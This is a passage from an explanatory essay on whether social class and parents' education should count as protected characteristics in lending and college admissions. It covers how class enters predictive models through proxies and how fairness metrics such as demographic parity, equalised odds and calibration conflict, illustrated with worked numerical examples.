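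Parents' schooling is less directly related to loan repayment. A mother's degree may affect where her son goes to college, which may affect his job, his pay and eventually his ability to repay. A lender that knows his pay, debts and payment history already has most of that information. Anything more that parents' schooling reveals is probably about family money, which can differ between a surgeon's son and a cleaner's son who earn the same salary. Even if a lender correctly predicted that the cleaner's son was the greater risk, he would be paying more interest because of his father's job.

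Wachter attributes to the legal scholar Larry Alexander the view that it is unreasonable to make decision-makers bear the cost of removing injustice. On that view, a lender may use an accurate generalisation even if past injustice made it accurate, and the injustice should be repaired through reparations. A lender could add that it already rewards family wealth in a less obvious way, since parents often help with a down payment.

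### Equal odds, different incomes

Carla earns $35,000, has some savings and pays a low rent. Dev earns $140,000 but has heavy debts and supports two households. Each asks for a one-year loan of $10,000 at 12% interest, and the lender estimates that each has a 95% chance of repaying. If the lender loses the full $10,000 on a default, its expected profit on either loan, before its own costs, is:

0.95 × $1,200 − 0.05 × $10,000 = $640

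The lender has already accounted for both incomes in its 95% figure. If it now approves Dev and rejects Carla, it cannot justify the decision by her ability to repay. It might have another commercial reason, such as hoping to sell Dev a large mortgage later. Income would then be relevant to the lender's profits, but for a reason unrelated to whether Carla can afford the loan she asked for.

De Schutter's argument is strongest when sellers and landlords reject people because of where their money comes from or where they live, even though those people can pay. One of his examples is the US federal voucher that helps low-income tenants pay rent. In Philadelphia, 67% of landlords refused to consider tenants who had one. Some of those landlords may have been avoiding the programme's paperwork, so the figure does not directly measure prejudice. ECOA addresses a similar problem in lending by protecting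 applicants whose income comes from public assistance.

A law could let lenders use income to estimate repayment but for nothing else. This would cost a careful lender little, but it would be difficult to enforce. Carla's 95% chance of repayment is an estimate that depends on how much weight the lender's model gives to income. A lender that preferred richer customers could build that preference into the estimate, lowering it to 90% before anyone compared Carla with Dev.

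### Equal grades, unequal schools

Elena and Farid are applying to the same college with the same grade average. Elena's high school offers two Advanced Placement courses, while Farid's offers twenty and has a counsellor who works almost entirely on college applications.

Whether the quality of her school helps or harms Elena depends on what the college is looking for. Farid may look stronger if the college wants to predict first-year grades, because he has probably covered more advanced material, but Elena may look stronger if it wants students who will gain the most from good teaching, because she earned the same grades with less help.

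De Schutter describes an admissions programme at Israel's most prestigious universities that counts disadvantage in an applicant's favour. It began in the mid-2000s and takes into account the applicant's high school, neighbourhood, family finances and parents' education. A law that barred colleges from considering class at all would end such programmes, which is one reason De Schutter wants the protection to cover only disadvantaged people.

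A college could also count parents' education against an applicant and defend this as relevant. Toutkoushian and colleagues found a graduation gap between first-generation and other students that family income and school grades did not fully explain, so a model trained to predict graduation might become more accurate by giving first-generation applicants lower scores.

The weakness in that defence is that a college helps produce the outcome it predicts, because its financial aid, advice and teaching all affect who graduates. How people treat a group can also affect how its members perform. De Schutter cites an experiment in Uttar Pradesh, India, in which 321 low-caste and 321 high-caste pupils solved mazes. The low-caste pupils did significantly worse when the researchers publicly revealed everyone's caste. The experiment is a reason to be careful about treating a group's past results as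 a fact about its members, although caste in India differs from parental education in the United States.

### Leaving it to voters

Judges protect some minorities because a small, unpopular group can lose every vote and may need a court to defend it. But low-income people are not a small group, and most American adults do not have a bachelor's degree. De Schutter sets out the resulting objection that every society accepts some inequality, and that voters are better placed than judges to decide how much.

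Marshall doubted that voters would fix school funding in Texas, because the richer districts had a strong interest in keeping it as it was. He also cited data from the 1968 presidential election showing that people with less education were less likely to vote. That is a particular problem for first-generation applicants, whose parents by definition have less education.

De Schutter cites a study of 136 countries between 1981 and 2011 that found that rich people had more political power than poor people as income inequality grew. The study covers politics in general, so it cannot show that wealthy people have blocked any particular law on lending or admissions. He adds that low-income people in Canada have been able to rely on the constitution's equality clause, partly because judges accepted that people receiving public assistance could not count on elections to protect them.

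The argument from politics is about who should decide whether to protect class. It supports judges leaving the question to elected lawmakers, as the majority did in *Rodriguez*, but it is not a reason for Congress to reject a bill adding class to ECOA.

### Prices that depend on income

Shops sell bread only to people who can pay for it, and hardly anyone calls this discrimination. Lending is more complicated because the price of a loan depends on who is borrowing. If a lender loses everything when a borrower defaults on a one-year loan, then, ignoring its other costs, it breaks even at an interest rate of *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), where *d* is the chance of default.

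Suppose 5% of higher-income borrowers default and 12% of lower-income borrowers do. The break-even interest rates are 5.3% and 13.6%. If the law forbids the lender to consider income, and the lender has no other way to tell the two groups apart, it has to charge both the same rate. With equal numbers in each group, the average default rate is 8.5% and everyone pays 9.3%.

Lower-income borrowers gain from this at first, but higher-income borrowers now pay 4 points more than their risk requires, so some will stop borrowing. If half of the higher-income borrowers leave, the average default rate rises to 9.7% and the break-even rate to 10.7%, which gives the rest another reason to leave. Economists call this adverse selection. In the worst case, only the lower-income borrowers remain, and they pay the same 13.6% as before.

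This is a convincing argument against banning lenders from considering income at all, but De Schutter does not propose such a ban. He acknowledges that in many areas people generally accept that goods are sold according to what buyers can pay. He makes exceptions for essentials such as water, food and health care, and he includes education among the services nobody should be denied because they cannot pay. His argument therefore has wider consequences for colleges than for most consumer lenders.

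Some economists argue instead that competition will get rid of discrimination without help from the law. A lender that rejects Carla out of prejudice gives up $640 in expected profit, which a rival can earn by lending to her. There is some truth in this, since companies such as Upstart have a commercial reason to look for good borrowers whom other lenders have missed.

De Schutter replies that markets also reflect the prejudices of customers. A landlord may reject a poor tenant because the neighbours would complain, and lose nothing by it. Generalising about a group is also cheaper than assessing each person. He adds that employers may avoid someone who has long been unemployed because they assume other employers had a good reason to reject that person. Something similar could happen in lending if every lender buys the same credit score. Carla would look equally risky to all of them, and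 no rival would notice the mistake.

### De Schutter's case for a ban

De Schutter's main argument is that people in poverty face prejudice much as protected groups do. He uses the word "povertyism" for negative stereotypes about poor people, such as the belief that they are lazy or do not keep their commitments. He thinks these beliefs are strongest where people see society as a fair contest, because poverty then looks like a personal failure.

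In a French test, researchers sent employers CVs, some of which contained signs of poverty, such as an address in a temporary housing shelter. They found a net discrimination rate of 30% against those CVs. In the Netherlands, teachers advised low-income pupils to choose a lower level of secondary school than their standardised test scores indicated. The Dutch finding is more troubling for admissions, because it suggests that teachers can misjudge poorer pupils even when they have an objective score to consult.

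Both findings concern people who could see signs of poverty, and neither measures how often a lender's model makes the same mistake. But they do answer one point in *Rodriguez*, where Powell wrote that the residents of poor school districts had no history of purposeful unequal treatment. Whatever was true of those districts, employers do sometimes treat people worse because they seem poor.

De Schutter wants the law to cover indirect discrimination as well, which is roughly what American lawyers call disparate impact. This would be a far bigger change than a ban on deliberate mistreatment. Almost everything a lender considers, including savings, down payments and the ratio of debts to income, puts poorer applicants at a disadvantage. So do many things that colleges value, such as an unpaid summer in a laboratory. Someone could challenge nearly any of these criteria, and the lender or college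 would have to defend it.

An institution that has to defend a rule would not necessarily have to drop it, and a debt-to-income limit that accurately predicts default would probably survive. But defending every ordinary criterion could be burdensome, and lawmakers who are willing to stop a bank from rejecting people because of their address may not want to require it. De Schutter would also require "reasonable accommodation", which means considering a poor person's individual circumstances. For example, an employer might have to give credit for skills that an applicant learned without earning a diploma.

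### Groups that a model creates

Wachter asks what happens when a program sorts people into groups of its own, which she calls "algorithmic groups", rather than whether poor people resemble the groups that the law already protects. Some algorithmic groups have familiar names, such as dog owners, gamblers, single parents and the poor, while others have no name because the program has defined them by things like mouse movements or patterns of web traffic.

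Sandra Wachter argues that a group created by an algorithm can be as hard to leave as one a person is born into. She calls this "artificial immutability" and gives five causes: opacity, vagueness, instability, "involuntariness and invisibility", and the lack of a social concept.

Suppose a lender's model puts an applicant named Gloria into a group with a high default rate, based partly on how she types and when she uses her phone. Nobody tells her that the group exists, and the explanation she gets is too vague to act on. The group changes whenever the lender updates the model. She does not notice the habits that put her in it, and there is no ordinary word for its members. She could still be in the group even if her income doubled last year.

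Wachter's examples include lenders that judge people by how fast they scroll through a website or whether they use capital letters on a form. Both examples go back to a 2013 news report, so they show what lenders were trying then and are poor evidence of what is common now.

She argues that anti-discrimination law exists partly to let people plan their lives. Someone who knows that a college wants good grades can study for them, but Gloria cannot plan around a rule she doesn't know about. On this view, the criteria for important decisions should therefore be stable, transparent and ethically acceptable, and have a proven or at least intuitive connection to the decision.

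Wachter acknowledges that algorithmic groups fit existing law badly. Judges usually ask whether one group was treated worse than a comparable one, and people who scroll quickly may have no sensible comparison group. Many accounts hold that discrimination is wrong because it rests on a belief that some people are inferior, and a program has no such belief. Private companies are also mostly free to make arbitrary decisions. A critic could accept everything Wachter says about Gloria and still conclude that the remedy is a right to know how lenders score people, which would not require a new protected group.

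The theory also helps poor people less than it first appears to. Gloria would have the same complaint if she were rich. And a bank that openly refused to lend to anyone earning under $50,000 would be using a stable, transparent rule with an obvious connection to repayment. People would still dispute whether the rule was ethically acceptable, which was the original question about class.

Parents' schooling is different because Wachter also argues that criteria should, with some exceptions, depend only on things a person can control. A college that favored the children of graduates would fail that test even if it announced the policy, since applicants can't choose whether their parents went to college.

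## How class enters a model through other data

A college could remove the question about parents' schooling from its application form and still have a model that gives lower scores to first-generation applicants. High school, essays, activities and home address vary with family background, so a model that receives them also receives much of the information in the missing answer. Inputs like these, which carry information about a group label the model never received, are called *proxies*.

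### How weak signals add up

Suppose 400 of a lender's 1,000 applicants have low incomes. The lender's model receives the college each applicant attended but not their income. Of the low-income applicants, 70% went to one of a certain group of colleges, compared with 20% of the others.

- Low-income applicants from these colleges: 70% × 400 = 280
- Other applicants from these colleges: 20% × 600 = 120

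Of the 400 applicants from these colleges, 280 (70%) have low incomes, compared with 40% of all applicants and 20% of those who went elsewhere. Knowing where someone went to college therefore helps predict whether they have a low income. A lender could get a similar result by replacing each college's name with its cohort default rate, the share of its former students who default on federal student loans.

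Suppose the file also records whether an applicant has a prepaid phone. 30% of low-income applicants have one, compared with 10% of the others. Within each income group, having one is unrelated to which college the applicant attended.

- Low-income applicants with both signals: 30% × 280 = 84
- Other applicants with both signals: 10% × 120 = 12

Of these 96 people, 84 (87.5%) have low incomes. This calculation applies Bayes' rule, which is quicker to use with odds. The odds of a low income start at 400 to 600, or 2/3. Each signal multiplies the odds by its frequency among low-income applicants divided by its frequency among other applicants. These ratios are 3.5 and 3, so the odds become 2/3 × 3.5 × 3 = 7, or seven to one.

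Much weaker signals can also show that an applicant is likely to be low-income if there are enough of them. Ten signals that are each only 1.2 times as common among low-income applicants as among others would together raise the chance that an applicant is low-income from 40% to about 80%, and someone checking them one at a time would probably find nothing to worry about. Ten real signals would usually add less than this because they overlap. A home address and a high school, for example, partly repeat the same information. If everyone from the listed colleges had a prepaid phone and nobody else did, the phone would add nothing and the chance would stay at 70%.

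### Why a model uses the signals

The lender trains its model to predict default, and the model never has to estimate anyone's income along the way. Suppose 10% of low-income borrowers default and 4% of the others do, and that neither colleges nor phones have any connection with default except through income. The lender's past records would then show these default rates:

| Borrowers | Share with low incomes | Default rate |
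|---|---|---|
| Attended other colleges | 20% | 5.2% |
| Everyone | 40% | 6.4% |
| Attended the listed colleges | 70% | 8.2% |
| Attended the listed colleges and have a prepaid phone | 87.5% | 9.25% |
| Low-income borrowers | 100% | 10% |

A model trained on these records will give an applicant with both signals a risk of 9.25%, close to the 10% it would give if the records also showed that she had a low income. It will also give 9.25% to the 12 higher-income applicants with both signals, whose true risk is 4%.

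If both income groups defaulted equally often, every row of the table would show the same default rate, and the college and phone data would not help the model predict default. A model therefore picks up class when its inputs carry information about class and its target also varies with class. The target may vary with class because money affects the outcome or because the people who recorded the outcome were biased.

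### Stand-ins, independent predictors and mixed inputs

The colleges in this example are a pure stand-in for income, because they vary with income but don't help predict default among borrowers with the same income. By contrast, a sudden jump in card borrowing would be an independent predictor if it were equally common among rich and poor borrowers and often came before a default in both groups. A lender could then use it without learning anything about class.

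Many inputs reflect both an applicant's class and something relevant to the decision. Low-income people are less likely to have savings, so savings are partly a sign of class, but they also help anyone get through a month without pay.

Legal writers disagree about which of these inputs to call proxies. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, describes a broad definition that covers any input highly correlated with a protected characteristic, and a narrow one that covers only inputs with no other predictive value. She thinks the narrow definition is very hard to apply because nobody has a complete account of why people default. Even ZIP codes, the standard example of a proxy for race, contain information about local property markets that is relevant to mortgage default. She argues that in most cases nobody can separate an input's role as a proxy for a group from its independent predictive value.

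Mixed inputs are harder to handle because deleting them also removes information that helps some poorer applicants. Suppose 20% of low-income borrowers and 70% of higher-income borrowers have savings. At both income levels, 3% of borrowers with savings and 9% of those without savings default. A lender that approves anyone with a default risk below 7% will approve only the borrowers with savings, who make up 20% of the low-income group and 70% of the higher-income group.

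The lender decides that this gap of 50 percentage points is unfair and deletes savings from the model. If the remaining inputs still reveal who has a low income, the model will give everyone in an income group that group's average risk:

- Low-income borrowers: 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 9% = 7.8%
- Higher-income borrowers: 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 9% = 4.8%

The lender now rejects every low-income borrower and approves every higher-income one, so the gap has doubled to 100 points. Real inputs would not reveal income this perfectly, but the example shows that low-income savers lose most from the deletion, because they can no longer show that they are safer than their group's average.

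### What happened when Gillis deleted inputs

Gillis tested deletion with a hypothetical lender. She added simulated defaults to real mortgage applications from Boston and trained a model on 2,000 applicants with more than 40 inputs each. Because the defaults are simulated, her results illustrate how deletion works but do not measure risk among real borrowers. She studied race, age and marital status, not class.

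When she removed race and the ten inputs most closely correlated with it, the difference between the median predicted risks of white and minority borrowers shrank but did not disappear. Part of the reduction came from the fact that a model with fewer inputs is less able to tell any two borrowers apart. The remaining inputs still carried information about race, because inputs can reveal it in combination even when none does alone.

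Gillis also explains how leaving out the group label can widen a gap. In her example, ability is equally common in every racial group, but discrimination keeps some able minority students out of college. A lender cannot observe ability, so it uses college attendance instead. Not attending college is therefore weaker evidence of low ability for a minority borrower than for a white one, but a model without race has to give it the same weight for both.

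The same could happen with parents' education. A hypothetical pool of borrowers has 1,000 whose parents have degrees and 1,000 whose parents do not. In each group, half are able and default 2% of the time, and the other half default 10% of the time, so the true average is 6% in both. The only borrowers who go to college are all 500 able children of graduates and 250 of the able first-generation borrowers, because the other 250 able first-generation borrowers could not afford it.

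| | Model without parents' education | Model with parents' education |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, attended college | 2% | 2% |
| Predicted risk, no college, parents have degrees | 8.4% | 10% |
| Predicted risk, no college, first-generation | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| Average predicted risk, parents have degrees | 5.2% | 6% |
| Average predicted risk, first-generation | 6.8% | 6% |

Leaving out parents' education creates a gap of 1.6 points between two groups that are equally likely to repay, and including it removes the gap. But including such information can also increase disparities, since a model could use parents' education to charge a cleaner's son more than a surgeon's. Gillis concludes that the effect is hard to predict, so leaving the information out is not a reliable way to reduce disparities.

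Another proposal would limit lenders to a list of approved inputs, such as income and traditional credit scores. Gillis objects that traditional inputs can also be proxies, and that they omit relevant information. Credit scores have often counted mortgage payments but not rent, so ten years of on-time rent payments may not raise a tenant's score. In that case, adding rent records could make the model more accurate and fairer to people who do not own a home.

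### Phones and email addresses

Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, measured how much a lender could learn from data that almost any website can collect. They studied 270,399 purchases from an online furniture shop in Germany between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop sent the goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay, so each purchase was in effect a small, short-term loan. The researchers counted a customer as defaulting if the shop passed the unpaid bill to a debt collector, which happened about three and a half months after the order on average.

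For about 94% of the purchases, the shop also had a score from a credit bureau. Among these, 0.94% ended in default. The rate varied a good deal with the customer's device and email provider:

| Customers | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Apple's iOS | 1.07% |
| Android | 1.79% |
| T-Online email, which comes with a premium internet package | 0.51% |
| Yahoo email | 1.96% |
| Mac computer and T-Online email | 0.36% |
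| Android and Yahoo email | 4.30% |

Android users defaulted 1.7 times as often as iOS users, and Yahoo users almost four times as often as T-Online users. Customers with the riskiest combination of device and email provider in the table defaulted twelve times as often as those with the safest.

The researchers then built a model from ten such details, including the time of day and whether the customer mistyped an email address. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen customer who paid. Random guessing would score 50%. The credit bureau score alone reached 68.3%, the ten details alone reached 69.6%, and the two together reached 73.6%. The researchers wrote in the working paper that the details "equal or exceed" the bureau score, but used the more cautious "match" in the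 journal version (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020).

This is good evidence that trivial details can predict default, but weaker evidence that they do so by revealing class. Berg and colleagues did not have the customers' incomes. They relied on American research that found owning an iOS device to be one of the best predictors of a top-quarter income, and on T-Online's reputation for serving richer customers. They also acknowledge that a phone may reflect character as well as money, since people who care about status may be more likely to buy an iPhone. The device could therefore be a stand-in for class or reflect both class and character, and the study cannot determine which.

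As Gillis points out, changing phones would probably not make anyone a safer borrower. It could still improve the customer's score, but Berg and colleagues note that some of the details, such as the device or a paid email account, are costly to change. A poorer customer would have to spend money to look less risky.

The definition of default could also include customers who ran short of cash for a few months but later paid everything they owed, since the debt collector eventually recovered the full amount in about 40% of cases. People with little money in the bank are presumably more likely to fall into this group.

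On the other hand, the details were about as accurate for customers with too little credit history to have a bureau score as for everyone else. A lender that could not use other data might turn all of those customers down. A rule against using such details would protect some poorer applicants but keep others from getting credit.

### What essays reveal about income

For college applications, researchers could compare the inputs directly with income. Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021), in *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income*, studied a random sample of about 60,000 people who applied to the University of California in November 2016. Each applicant wrote four essays of up to 350 words and reported their household income.

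The researchers measured the essays in two ways. One program grouped words that often appear together into 70 topics and estimated how much of each applicant's writing belonged to each topic. Another program measured 89 features of style, such as punctuation, pronouns and long words. The researchers then tested how well each set of measurements predicted income, using applicants whose essays had not been used to fit the prediction.

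| Information used | Share of the variation in household income explained |
|---|---|
| SAT total score | 12% |
| Essay style | 13% |
| Essay topics | 16% |
| Style and topics together | 17% |

Applicants from richer families tended to write more about big questions and human nature, while those from poorer families wrote more about tutoring programmes and managing their time. Each link was fairly weak. The topic most associated with tutoring, for example, had a correlation of only −0.25 with income. But together, the topics predicted income better than SAT scores did, even though critics have called the SAT a "wealth test". The University of California stopped considering SAT scores in 2021 but continued to ask for essays.

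Explaining 16% of the variation still leaves a lot of room for error about any one applicant. An earlier study, *AI and Holistic Review* (Alvero, Arthurs and colleagues, 2020), gives a better idea of how accurate a guess would be. It used 283,676 essays by 93,136 Latinx applicants to a selective public university system, and trained programs to predict whether each writer's household income was above or below the median of about $43,000. Random guesses would be right half the time. The best program had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 74%. Because every applicant identified as Latinx, differences between Latinx applicants and other ethnic groups cannot explain the result.

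A model that scores essays, such as Virginia Tech's, therefore receives information about income even if its only input is the text. Neither study examined whether readers or scoring models gave richer applicants better marks, and both relied on the incomes applicants reported.

Essays can also predict how well students will do, which makes them a possible mixed input. *The topography of thought*, a newer study, found that students whose application essays covered more ground went on to get higher grades. One explanation is that some families pass on a style of writing that college teachers reward. But the study found much the same link in subjects with little essay writing, such as engineering and nursing, which makes essay marking a less likely explanation. Family background could still explain the link, because students from richer families may also do better in engineering.

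### How researchers test for proxies

The most direct test is to predict the group label from the model's inputs, as the two essay studies did with income. Gillis ran the same kind of test on her mortgage data and could predict from the other information in the file whether an applicant was older than the local median (AUC 0.84) and the applicant's marital status (AUC 0.90). Such results show that a model could reconstruct the label, but not that it does. In the earlier lending example, if rich and poor borrowers defaulted equally often, colleges would reveal income just as well, but the model would not use them. Low accuracy does not prove safety either, since a more flexible program might find a pattern that the first one missed.

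*Ablation* shows more about what a model uses. The tester removes an input, retrains the model, and compares its accuracy and the gap between groups before and after. This can miss a proxy that has a substitute. If a file contains both a home address and a high school, removing only one may change very little because the other provides similar information, so the tester could conclude that neither matters. Removing them together avoids this, but a file with 40 inputs has more than a trillion possible combinations. Ablation also cannot show whether an input that widens the gap is a stand-in or a mixed input, because removing either kind can change both accuracy and the gap.

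To tell these apart, a tester can hold class fixed and measure how much the input still adds to the prediction. A pure stand-in should add nothing among people of the same class. Alvero and colleagues used a similar approach to test whether essays predict SAT scores only because both are related to income. Essay topics explained 49% of the variation in SAT scores across all applicants. When the researchers divided applicants into ten income groups, topics still explained about 40% within the middle groups and 25% to 30% within the richest. Income therefore did not fully explain the link between essays and scores, although applicants with similar incomes can still differ in wealth and parents' schooling.

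An unreliable class label can make a stand-in for income look like a useful predictor in its own right. Suppose the earlier lender, whose list of colleges predicts default only because it reveals income, tests that list using an unreliable income label. Only 70% of the people labeled low-income really are, and the errors are unrelated to which college they attended. Among people with that label, 9.3% of those from the listed colleges default, compared with 6.8% of those from other colleges. The lender would think that college adds information beyond income, when it only helps show whose income label is wrong. Class labels such as fee waivers and first-generation status are often at least this unreliable.

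Gillis describes a stricter check that Robert Bartlett and colleagues have proposed, the "input accountability test". It splits each input into a part that predicts the outcome and a part that does not. If the second part is correlated with a protected characteristic, the lender has to drop the input. Gillis doubts that even traditional credit inputs would pass. If class were the protected characteristic, savings would probably fail, even though the lender in the earlier example approved some low-income borrowers only because of their savings.

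All of these tests also depend on the model's target being valid. If a college's readers undervalue essays about supermarket jobs, an input that helps predict the readers' marks will look useful even among applicants with the same income and parental education.

Gillis would rather have regulators examine a model's results than sort its inputs. A regulator would run the lender's finished model on hypothetical borrowers and compare the prices it gives to similar people in different groups. The regulator could do this before the lender made any loans, because the model can calculate a price before anyone applies. The regulator would still have to decide which borrowers count as similar and how large a gap to accept. Gillis does not set a general standard, because she thinks the right one depends on what discrimination law is meant to achieve.

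## Fairness metrics applied to income and first-generation groups

A regulator who judges lenders by their results, as Gillis recommends, has to choose which results to compare between groups, such as approval rates, approval rates among people who would have repaid, or repayment rates among people who got loans. Researchers call such comparisons *fairness metrics*. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, count more than twenty definitions of fairness in machine learning and find no consensus on which is best. Most of the research applies these metrics to race and sex, and at least one metric fails when income defines the groups.

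### One lender and 1,000 applicants

Suppose a lender receives 600 applications from higher-income people and 400 from low-income people.

| | Higher-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repay | 510 | 210 |
| Approved and default | 30 | 30 |
| Rejected, but would have repaid | 30 | 90 |
| Rejected, and would have defaulted | 30 | 70 |
| All applicants | 600 | 400 |

A lender does not know how many of the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it has to estimate any metric that depends on that number.

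In the formulas below, *A* = 1 means that the lender approves an applicant, *Y* = 1 means that the applicant repays or would have repaid, and *G* is the applicant's income group. P(*A* = 1 | *G* = low) is the share of low-income applicants who get a loan. Four such rates cover most of the metrics:

| Rate | Higher-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among all applicants | 540/600 = 90% | 240/400 = 60% |
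| Approval among those who would repay | 510/540 = 94% | 210/300 = 70% |
| Approval among those who would default | 30/60 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Repayment among the approved | 510/540 = 94% | 210/240 = 87.5% |

### Demographic parity and the four-fifths rule

*Demographic parity* means equal approval rates:

P(*A* = 1 | *G* = low) = P(*A* = 1 | *G* = higher)

The lender misses parity because its approval rate for low-income applicants is 30 percentage points lower than for other applicants. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) proves that an auditor can also test for parity by comparing the makeup of the approved and rejected groups. Low-income people are 40% of the applicants, so under parity they would be 40% of each group. They are 31% of the approved and 73% of the rejected.

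The *p%-rule* divides the lower approval rate by the higher one and requires the result to be at least *p*%. Here the result is 60 ÷ 90, or 67%. With *p* set at 80, this is the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 federal guidelines on hiring and covers race, sex and ethnic group. To pass, the lender would have to approve 72% of low-income applicants, or 48 more people. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, describe ratios of this kind as the most common regulatory approach to auditing lenders.

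Ratios and differences can give opposite impressions. A college that admits 5% of richer applicants and 3% of poorer ones has a gap of only 2 points, but its ratio is 60%. A lender that approves 95% of richer applicants and 78% of poorer ones passes the four-fifths rule, yet it rejects poorer applicants more than four times as often. The rule is also unreliable when there are few applicants. A lender that approves nine of ten richer applicants and six of ten poorer ones fails it, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly 30% of the time. Hurlin and colleagues therefore prefer a statistical test, which takes the number of applicants into account.

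In *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2026) used demographic parity and the p%-rule on applications to the computer science department at the University of California, Irvine. They measured the gap separately for low-income and first-generation applicants.

Demographic parity does not depend on who repays. The lender could satisfy it by rejecting another 180 higher-income applicants, which would bring both groups' approval rates to 60% without helping anyone. It could also approve many low-income people who will default, and Hurlin and colleagues warn that a default may harm a borrower far more than a refusal. The metric is easier to defend when the recorded outcomes are suspect, as when a college's readers have undervalued essays about supermarket jobs.

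### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

*Equal opportunity* means equal approval rates among the people who would repay:

P(*A* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = low) = P(*A* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *G* = higher)

The lender rejects 30% of the low-income applicants who would have repaid, compared with 6% of the higher-income ones. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, think comparing rejection rates among applicants who would have repaid is close to what American courts have looked for in credit cases, because judges generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants. Those cases concern only the traits listed in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

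*Equalised odds* adds a second condition, that people who would default also have equal chances of approval across groups. The lender approves 50% of higher-income defaulters and 30% of low-income ones. It is more likely to give higher-income applicants a loan they cannot repay and less likely to refuse them one they can, so both kinds of mistake favour them.

In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) tested whether dropout predictions were fair to first-generation students and students with high financial need. Their models predicted which students at a large American public university would not return after a year. The researchers compared the groups on overall accuracy, the share of actual dropouts the model identified (equal opportunity) and the share of continuing students it correctly did not flag (predictive equality).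 A college would use such predictions to offer help, so errors mainly harm the dropouts the model misses.

For students on campus, the model's performance differed on every metric between groups defined by income, first-generation status, gender and minority status. The largest differences were in the share of dropouts it identified. Removing these four labels from the model did not significantly change its accuracy or the gaps between groups.

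Equal accuracy is the least informative of these metrics. In the test year, 17.9% of first-generation students on campus dropped out, compared with 13.5% of other students. A program that predicted nobody would drop out would be right for 82.1% of the first group and 86.5% of the second, a gap of 4.4 points, even though it treated every student identically.

Equal opportunity has an important weakness as a measure of fairness across classes. It counts only borrowers who would repay as qualified, so it leaves out someone who defaults because she lost her job and had no savings. Kumar and colleagues note that Wachter and her co-authors call such metrics "bias-preserving" because they take recorded outcomes as given.

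### Calibration

Many lenders calculate a score first and then apply a cut-off. A score *S* is *calibrated* if it means the same chance of repayment in every group:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = low) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = higher) = *s*

Researchers also use a weaker condition called *sufficiency*, under which the two groups must repay at the same rate at each score, but the score does not have to equal that rate.

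It might seem that the lender fails, since 94% of its higher-income borrowers repay and only 87.5% of its low-income ones do. But suppose that it gave out these scores and approved everyone above 70%:

| Score (chance of repaying) | Higher-income applicants | Low-income applicants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 520 | 120 | Approve |
| 80% | 20 | 120 | Approve |
| 60% | 0 | 100 | Reject |
| 50% | 60 | 60 | Reject |

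If every score is exactly right for both groups, 494 + 16 = 510 of the approved higher-income applicants and 114 + 96 = 210 of the approved low-income applicants repay, which matches the lender's original figures. The score is perfectly calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, but the lender still fails every other test described so far.

Repayment rates among approved borrowers differ between the groups because half of the approved low-income borrowers are 80% likely to repay, whereas nearly all of the approved higher-income borrowers are 95% likely to. Coots and colleagues call this the problem of *inframarginality*. An average over everyone above a cut-off depends on how far above it people are, so it is poor evidence of whether the lender applied the same standard to both groups.

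Researchers have proposed testing a lender's fairness by comparing its profits across groups. A lender that prices risk accurately should earn about the same return from each group, and higher returns from one group suggest that its members are paying too much. On 79,251 three-year loans from an online platform, the annual return was 7.7% on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It was 9.1% for women and 8.3% for men. The researchers traced these differences to poor calibration. A model built from the platform's own data, without race or gender, underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women. They did not test income, though the same method would work for it.

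Calibration is also a weak guarantee of fairness. Hurlin and colleagues point out that ordinary training tends to produce sufficiency on its own, at least when the other inputs reveal the group label. A score can be calibrated but uninformative. If the lender gave every low-income applicant the group's average of 75%, the score would be correct on average but would not help the careful savers among them.

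### Why no lender can pass every test

Suppose a new law requires the lender to approve 90% of low-income applicants as well, or 360 people. Only 300 low-income applicants would repay, so the repayment rate among those approved cannot exceed 300 ÷ 360, or 83%. With its actual scores, the lender would have to add the 100 people scored at 60% and 20 of those scored at 50%. Of these 120 people, 70 would repay and 50 would default, and the repayment rate among all 360 would fall to 78%.

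The lender also could not equalize repayment rates by approving more higher-income applicants who would default. There are only 60 of them, so even if the lender approved them all, 480 of its 540 higher-income borrowers, or 89%, would repay. Equal repayment rates are therefore impossible if the lender approves 90% of each group.

The conflict follows from counting the same people in two ways. The share of a group that is both approved and repays equals

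approval rate × repayment among the approved

and also

share of the group who would repay × approval among those who would repay.

In the low-income group, 75% of applicants would repay (the base rate) and the lender approves 70% of them, so 52.5% of all applicants in the group are approved and would repay. Multiplying the group's 60% approval rate by the 87.5% repayment rate among approved applicants gives the same figure. The other group's base rate is 90%. Because the base rates differ, a lender that equalises both the overall approval rate and the approval rate among repayers will have different repayment rates among approved applicants in the two groups.

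Equalised odds runs into a similar problem, which is easiest to see with odds. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an approved borrower repays are

(approval among repayers ÷ approval among defaulters) × the group's odds of repaying

The second factor, the ratio of repayers to defaulters, is 9 for higher-income applicants (540 to 60) and 3 for low-income ones (300 to 100). Equalised odds makes the first factor the same in both groups, so the odds of repayment are always three times as high for approved higher-income borrowers as for approved low-income ones. If the lender approved 90% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each group, 96% of its higher-income borrowers and 90% of its low-income borrowers would repay. The difference disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or the lender never approves a defaulter.

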